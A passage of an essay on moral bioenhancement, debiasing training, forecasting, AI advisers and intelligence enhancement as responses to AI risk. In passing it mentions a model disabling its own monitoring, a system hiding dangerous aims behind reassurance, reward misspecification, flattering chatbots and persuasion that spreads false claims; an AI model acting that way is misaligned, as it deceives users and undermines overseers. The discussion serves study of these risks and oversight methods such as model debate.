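Real treatments would raise a similar question about who would control them. If people are too flawed to manage the technology they have, it is unclear why anyone should trust them with a technology for changing minds. Sparrow calls this a "bootstrapping" problem. A government could probably find a drug that makes citizens docile more easily than one that makes them just. Only a country with strong democratic institutions and citizens who respect each other's rights could safely give its government this power, and Sparrow thinks such a country would probably not need the drug.

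Persson and Savulescu partly concede the point. According to Sparrow, they acknowledged it in an earlier paper without resolving it, and Kudlek also describes the wise use of such treatments as an open question in their account. The difficulty is acute because Persson and Savulescu expect voters to reject costly laws that help distant people, and those same voters would have to approve and pay for a treatment meant to make them care more.

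A decent reply is that people don't have to be morally perfect to start improving. Smokers buy nicotine patches because they want to crave cigarettes less, and people might likewise choose to become less selfish. Some might take a drug to improve their marriage and become better citizens as a side effect. Slightly kinder voters could then support a slightly better policy.

But someone wearing bad spectacles soon notices that they don't work, whereas someone who has had a bad moral treatment must assess it with the judgement it has altered. A person whom the treatment has made fiercely loyal to a small group, for example, may feel morally improved. Other people would have to check the results against standards they had agreed on beforehand. Good institutions provide such checks, so the reply relies on institutions that will fail if premise (4) is true.

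### Which AI risks altruism would reduce

Persson and Savulescu's case for moral enhancement applies better to AI dangers that come from malice than to those that come from negligence. A criminal who uses an AI system to ruin strangers might stop if he felt sympathy for them. But Harris repeats the astronomer Martin Rees's worry that a "village idiot" with modern technology could cause a disaster without meaning any harm. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence may be just as great a problem, and say they claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary, not sufficient.

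More sympathy would reduce some carelessness. For example, a driver who cares about pedestrians slows down near a school. But it would not have helped the designers of the simulated gardener that put a bucket over its head, because they failed to foresee what behavior their reward would encourage. Sympathy also would not correct false beliefs about a danger, and Buchanan and Powell think such beliefs explain much of the American opposition to climate action.

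Altruism could do the most good where the danger comes from competition. In the basic game between two AI developers, each gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose each developer also values the other's payoff at a fraction *a* of its own. If the other waits, waiting is worth 3 + 3*a* and racing is worth 4. If the other races, waiting is worth 4*a* and racing is worth 1 + *a*. Waiting is better in both cases when *a* is more than one third, so moderate concern for a rival would end the race without a treaty.

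This is a better argument for moral enhancement than anything in the drug trials, but it works only if the treatment makes developers care about their competitors. A drug that worked as oxytocin did in De Dreu's experiments would instead strengthen loyalty to one's own company or country. Both developers also have to change. If only one does, it waits and gets nothing while the other races ahead, and the less scrupulous side ends up with the technology. Concern for humanity as a whole can also be a reason to race, because a developer who believes that its rival would endanger everybody will be more determined to win the more it cares.

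Greater altruism can restrain malice, but the gradual loss of human influence to AI involves little malice. An official can contribute to that loss out of kindness, for example by automating a benefits office so that poor families get their money sooner.

Drugs for moral enhancement would probably also arrive too late if governments had only two years to prepare for advanced AI. A new drug usually takes ten years or more to develop and test, and nobody has a promising candidate for this purpose. This weakens the best defence of premise (4), which was that institutions may be too slow if the shortest forecasts of AI progress are right.

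### Volunteers and compulsion

Greater altruism could also make some dangerous people more dangerous. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2017 that moral bioenhancement might reduce the threat from some malicious agents and increase it from others, depending on their motives. Someone who thinks humanity inflicts unbearable suffering on animals might come to want humanity gone, and deeper compassion for animals could strengthen that wish. Kudlek cites a similar argument, that terrorists can be altruistic in devoting their lives to a cause. In a milder example, an engineer whose sympathy extended to an AI system might refuse to shut it down when it became unsafe.

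Voluntary treatment would tend to attract idealists, who are the wrong people to treat. Persson and Savulescu recognized in 2008 that the callous would stay away, and concluded that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water.

The benefit of a treatment that increased people's concern for others would depend heavily on who refused it. Suppose this concern follows a bell curve, and only people at least four standard deviations below the average would knowingly cause a global catastrophe. That is about 250,000 of the world's eight billion people. If the treatment raised everyone's concern by half a standard deviation, a fairly modest change, the number would fall roughly ninefold, to about 27,000. But if four-fifths of humanity took it and the 250,000 all refused, their number would not fall at all. Nobody knows whether the bell curve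 holds at such extremes, and some of the most dangerous people may not lack concern for others. Still, the example shows why small average effects could matter and why Persson and Savulescu once wanted moral enhancement to be compulsory.

The philosopher Vojin Rakić objects that compulsory enhancement would take away people's capacity for free moral choice, and so would itself be a kind of Ultimate Harm. He would encourage enhancement but not force it on anyone. Gibson (2020) reports in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* that Persson and Savulescu replied that some limits we never chose are good for us, such as a natural aversion to hurting others. Gibson adds that their more recent work has moved away from compulsion. Harris noticed the same change and complained that they had gone from ensuring that nobody destroys the world to merely motivating people to behave better. Dropping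 compulsion makes their position easier to defend, but it also gives up the promise to stop the last few dangerous people, which was why enhancement was supposed to be urgent.

Gibson looks for a middle way in herd immunity, in which vaccinating enough people protects the rest because the disease can no longer spread. If bad conduct spreads the same way, and each bad act prompts R others on average, it dies out once a perfectly effective treatment has reached a share 1 − 1/R of the population. If R is 1.5, treating a third is enough. This reasoning could apply to a habit of skipping safety tests that spreads from team to team in an AI company. The approach would not stop a lone fanatic who needs no example to follow. Gibson also assumes that a treatment exists and that people agree on what it should do.

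Using moral enhancement to curb the race between AI developers would mean treating perhaps a few hundred executives and senior researchers in several countries, which is less far-fetched than treating eight billion people. But each company would want proof that its rivals had taken the drug and that it was still working, and a blood test could confirm only the first. Inspectors with the power to enforce such a scheme in every leading laboratory could instead check directly whether the companies were racing.

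## Training, AI advice and cognitive enhancement

People can also try to improve their judgement without changing their moral character. Methods range from a lesson lasting about an hour to raising human intelligence in the hope that cleverer people will make AI safe.

### What a short course can do

Early attempts to train people out of cognitive biases had little success. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reported better results. In two experiments, 481 people in Pittsburgh either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a video for half an hour. Each experiment covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The game showed players their mistakes and let them practise avoiding them. Players' bias scores fell by 46 per cent in the first experiment and 32 per cent in the second.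 Two or three months later, the scores were still 35 and 24 per cent lower than at the start. The videos reduced bias by 19 and 26 per cent at first, and by about 20 per cent in the longer run.

Right after the training, people who had watched the video were better than the players at recognising biases but made more biased judgements. Learning to recognise a bias apparently does little to prevent it. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating similar tests.

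Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the game would affect a decision that students had no reason to connect with it. Business students in Paris decided whether a motor-racing team should compete on a cold day, in a case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on a cold morning in 1986. A graph of past engine failures at different temperatures looked inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without a failure, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail. Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72 per cent chose to race, compared with 59 per cent of the 182 who had.

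That is a good result for an hour and a half of training, but most of the trained students still sent the car out. The students had also picked their own training dates, and better decision-makers may have signed up early. This seems unlikely to explain the result, because the gap was wider (73 against 48 per cent) among students who did the training within three days of the case, before or after. A company deciding whether to release an AI model could make the students' mistake if it studied only the tests that the model failed.

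The people who would advise a government on AI can also benefit from training. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, recruited more than half of the analysts who assess national risks for one European country. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than master's students even before the training, and 40 minutes of training reduced the bias in both groups. Afterwards, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. This study, too, had no untrained group for comparison.

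Across all such research, the gains are smaller. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained student ahead of about 60 per cent of untrained ones. Every trial they reviewed had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found 12 adequate studies of whether the effects last at least two weeks, and only one of whether they carry over to new tasks.

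Longer teaching may do more than Coleman and colleagues' short lesson on expected value, which left Americans' priorities about extinction unchanged. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, report that a semester of training reduced four biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and that the effect lasted up to 16 months. The short lesson's result is therefore a poor guide to what a full course could achieve.

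### Forecasting for the intelligence agencies

Forecasting tournaments measure how accurately people predict real events, whereas tests of bias measure whether they avoid known mistakes. In 2011, a research agency of the American intelligence services began a tournament in which five university teams predicted political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The organisers used the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

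*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught them, for example, to start with how often similar events had happened before. The project also put the best 2 per cent of the first year's forecasters together in teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. The table shows average second-year scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open.

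| Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.32 |
| In teams, trained | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 |

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that training improved forecasts by roughly 10 per cent and collaboration by about another 10. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports similar gains from training, of 6 to 11 per cent, over four years of tournaments. Better methods of combining forecasts improved on a simple average by 35 per cent. The project's best combined forecasts were 60 per cent better than a simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone.

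The main adjustment in combining forecasts was to push the average away from 50 per cent. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each then sees separate evidence that justifies a forecast of 70 per cent. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. A plain average would give 70 per cent, which would be correct if both people had seen the same evidence.

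The largest of these gains came from arithmetic that a computer can do after people have finished their part. Because it works without changing human minds, it is some evidence against premise (4), that education and institutions cannot correct human failings in time.

### A question without an answer key

The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year, so forecasters soon learned how they had done and could adjust. Skill acquired this way can be narrow. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters, who get daily feedback, judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge.

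Scores also cannot show who is right about a single unlikely disaster. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 10 per cent. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0002 and 0.02, a tiny difference that is weak evidence of who judged better. If they had made the same two forecasts about 20 comparable but independent dangers, and none had occurred, that outcome would be nearly seven times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's (0.99^20 against 0.9^20). But nobody has 20 comparable dangers to score, and if the catastrophe kills everyone, no one will be left to score the forecasts.

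The lesson about similar past events also gives no clear guidance on advanced AI, because a course in probability cannot settle which events are the better comparison. People might compare AI with earlier technologies, none of which ended civilisation, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which brings to mind what humans did to other large animals.

Specialist knowledge can improve even long-range forecasts, at least for a slow process with earlier cases to study. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment would take at least ten years to give results, but some old forecasts can already be checked. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists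 did better than generalists at predicting which countries would seek nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been resolved by mid-2025. Their records are therefore no good reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, though the two estimates differ eightfold. A more promising use of forecasters is to ask them about nearer events, such as whether a developer will, within a year, catch a model disabling its own monitoring. Their answers would improve decisions in the meantime, even if the chance of such events leading to catastrophe remained a matter of judgement.

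### Machines that forecast and advise

Forecasters can now also consult AI. In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed the best language model on ForecastBench, a continuous test of forecasting accuracy, but the organisers projected that models would match them around the end of 2026.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, including Tetlock, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Some people used an assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and others used one designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Both groups were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than people who used a weaker model that offered no predictions. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the overconfident one by 29. Even flawed advice can be useful, but the study doesn't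 show that people can tell it from good advice.

Other proposals concern moral judgement. In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described an artificial moral adviser. A user would enter principles, such as buying only from companies that treat animals well, and the adviser would collect the facts and recommend the choice that best fits them. The adviser could correct for ignorance, haste and inconsistency, but it would do much less to correct bad principles, because it takes most of its standards from the user.

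Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers argued in 2020 that such an adviser would leave its user too passive. They prefer a Socratic assistant, which asks questions, points out contradictions and supplies facts but leaves the conclusion to the person. An engineer who planned to skip a safety test might have to explain why the same reason would not excuse a rival for doing so. The Socratic version is better suited to AI risk, where the user's starting assumptions are often in dispute. But it is slower, and a user who only wants an answer can easily go elsewhere.

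People may follow moral advice without noticing. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for each answer on different occasions. People tended to agree with whichever argument they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

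AI can also help groups deliberate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a language model summarise the common ground in small British groups discussing divisive policies. Participants preferred its summaries to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Such a tool would be useful to negotiators, although a group can agree on something false.

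### Whether talking to AI improves beliefs

An AI system that argues well can move people towards the truth or away from it. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs nearly immune to evidence.

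In a study reported in January 2026, Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version without the usual safeguards was as good at strengthening belief in the theory as at weakening it, and the standard version did nearly as well. People also liked the model better when it promoted the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, and a second conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

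AI models may become less accurate when developers try to make them more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on more than 700 political issues. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also made more of those claims false. In another 2025 study, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that a flattering chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain. People tended to see the flattering chatbot as unbiased and a chatbot that disagreed with them as biased.

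These experiments suggest that the effect of AI dialogue depends mostly on what designers ask the AI to do. This is a particular problem when people use AI to judge AI risk, because the companies that build the models stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from what the public believes about the models' safety.

### Asking AI about the danger of AI

Anyone who uses an AI adviser to judge the risk from AI is relying on the kind of system whose reliability is in question. Reassurance from a trustworthy adviser is probably sound, but a system hiding dangerous aims would also offer it, so reassurance is weak evidence of safety. A warning would be somewhat more informative, unless the model has merely learned to repeat warnings from its training data.

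A model's good record on other subjects is only limited evidence that its advice about AI is reliable. A model that predicts elections and wars accurately could still mislead people about itself, because it has no incentive to mislead them about elections. Asking several models adds little if their answers draw on much of the same training text, as their estimates of extinction risk do.

People can avoid some of the circularity by asking AI for things they can check rather than for a verdict. If a model reports a flaw in a safety test, an engineer can try to reproduce it without having to trust the model. People can also have two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate between two models that had read the stories,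 compared with 60 per cent without help.

The experimenters knew the correct answers, and the debaters could quote passages from the story, which the judges knew were genuine. People arguing about whether a future system will seek power have no such text to quote. AI can therefore more easily help people examine particular systems than decide how worried to be overall.

### Means of raising intelligence

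If people cannot safely hand the problem to machines, they might try to become better at solving it themselves. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analysed 743 forecasters, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness were among the main predictors of accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and have suggested using the time to make some people intelligent enough to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has promoted research on ways to make people more intelligent.

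Most new technologies fail many times before they work, and engineers learn from the failures what to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the first serious failure with a superintelligent system would leave no chance to try again, so somebody has to get the design right in advance. In their view, a much more intelligent researcher might see that a plan was flawed without trying it.

School is currently the most reliable way to raise intelligence. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds about one to five IQ points. Drugs have done less for healthy people. In a 2023 experiment by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues, 40 volunteers took stimulants or a placebo before working on puzzles about packing valuable items into a limited space. On the drugs they tried harder but worked less efficiently, and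 their solutions were slightly worse.

Companies already sell embryo selection for IQ. A laboratory reads the DNA of a couple's IVF embryos, and a formula predicts each one's IQ from thousands of genetic variants. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated the likely gain at about 2.5 points. Suppose that newer formulas' predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with IQ. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.4 × 15, or 6 points, across the population. Siblings differ less, so the standard deviation among one couple's embryos is 6/√2, or about 4.2 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it would give a gain of about 6.5 points. The real gain would be smaller if the formula worked less well within families, or if that embryo failed to implant.

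A gain of 6.5 IQ points would be hard to notice in one child, but it would make very high scores much more common. Out of 10,000 children with average parents, about 14 would normally have an IQ above 145. If selection raised everyone's IQ by 6.5 points without changing the spread, about 50 would. But these children might be no cleverer than the people who work on alignment now.

Larger gains would need methods that do not yet exist for people. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos in each of five laboratory generations could add up to 65 IQ points. This would require making eggs and sperm from embryonic cells. In 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group reported making human eggs from skin cells, but only about 9 per cent of those it fertilised developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

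Gene editing could in principle change many variants at once. In January 2025, Peter Visscher and colleagues, including Savulescu, modelled the use of such editing against diseases and cited a prediction that it would become feasible within three decades. Later that year, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made for him alone, which corrected one error in his liver cells. Raising an adult's intelligence this way would be harder, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects and the editing would have to reach cells throughout the brain.

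Brain interfaces have so far restored lost abilities. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. The implant let him converse again but did not improve his reasoning. Nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person more intelligent.

### Eighteen years of childhood

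A child born from an embryo selected in early 2027 will turn 18 in about 2045 and will probably not lead a research team before the 2050s. According to many current forecasts, AI will be able to automate AI research within the next few years. Faster science could improve embryo selection and editing, but it would not shorten childhood. The plan therefore works only if governments stop AI development for about two decades, and preferably three, which is far longer than Anthropic's six-week delay.

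Such a pause could easily fail. If a treaty had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of lasting 18 years and a 24 per cent chance of lasting 28. Chips and algorithms might also improve during the pause, so that smaller projects, which are easier to hide, could break the ban.

The plan is hard to reconcile with premise (4), the claim that institutions cannot manage the danger in time. For a pause of this length, people without any enhancement would have to maintain inspections, penalties and public support in many countries for a generation. If they could, premise (4) would be false. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, because they already treat the treaty as the urgent step and enhancement as a way to eventually end it safely.

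Ordinary researchers would also have those two decades to work on alignment. Waiting for the children is justified only if today's scientists couldn't solve the problem even with 20 more years, but moderately more intelligent people could. That might be true if alignment requires one very hard insight, but it is less likely if progress depends on experiments with powerful models, which the pause would forbid.

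The children would also make their own career choices. A very able young person may prefer music, or may join a company that wants to end the pause. A treatment for adults would avoid the wait and much of this uncertainty, since working alignment researchers could volunteer for it, but no such treatment is available.

### Which enhancement should come first

Persson and Savulescu oppose putting cognitive enhancement first, mainly because enhanced people might use their abilities badly. They argue that enhancement would speed up science and so give dangerous knowledge to more people, a few of whom would use it. Suppose one person in 10,000 is able to design a deadly virus, and one in a million wants to. If ability and malice are unrelated, a world of eight billion has on average 0.8 people with both. If the ability becomes ten times as common and malice stays the same, the average rises to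 8.

Harris replies that delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready kills people too, because cleverer scientists would find cures and defences sooner and prevent some of the deaths that happen every day. He also thinks that better reasoning is a large part of moral improvement. Racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs about other groups, and he credits its decline over the last century to education, public disapproval and law rather than to drugs.

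Better reasoning could also correct false beliefs about AI, but Harris admits that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Better reasoning will not fix that failing, and developers who race to build advanced AI despite their own public warnings may be an example of it.

The virus example applies less well to AI than to biology. A criminal doesn't need a high IQ if an AI system will supply the expertise, so access to such systems probably matters much more than a few IQ points. One good idea about alignment could benefit everybody, as one vaccine can, but every developer would have to adopt it, while a single attacker can act alone.

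Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, reject the choice between cognitive and moral enhancement. They argue that cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing intellectual life, which takes more than a store of facts. They describe Derek, who memorises so many sports statistics that he can no longer manage conversations or everyday decisions. He knows more truths than most people, but his intellectual life has gone wrong because he lacks wisdom, which includes knowing how to live well. In their view, wisdom is also a moral good, so anyone who really aims at cognitive enhancement already aims at some moral improvement. Being good also takes understanding, so moral enhancement has to improve thought as well.

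Carter and Gordon's argument is persuasive as an account of what people should want from enhancement, and it shows that the aims of cognitive and moral enhancement overlap. But it does not remove the danger Persson and Savulescu describe, which comes from products that achieve only part of the aim. A drug that sharpened only memory and concentration would help a poisoner whether or not it counted as an enhancement.

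The philosopher Elizabeth Fenton raises the dilemma that moral enhancement needs the very scientific advances Persson and Savulescu fear. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese try to resolve this by offering cognitive enhancement first to the researchers developing moral enhancement. Once a safe and effective moral treatment existed, other people could have cognitive enhancement only if they also took the moral treatment.

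Yudkowsky and Soares's plan is similar, with alignment researchers in place of moral scientists, and it has a similar weakness. Knowledge that helps make an AI system safe often also helps make it more capable, and an enhanced researcher can change employers. It would be impossible to impose Gordon and Ragonese's condition on an embryo, which cannot agree to anything, and the parents would be choosing for a child whose character nobody can predict.
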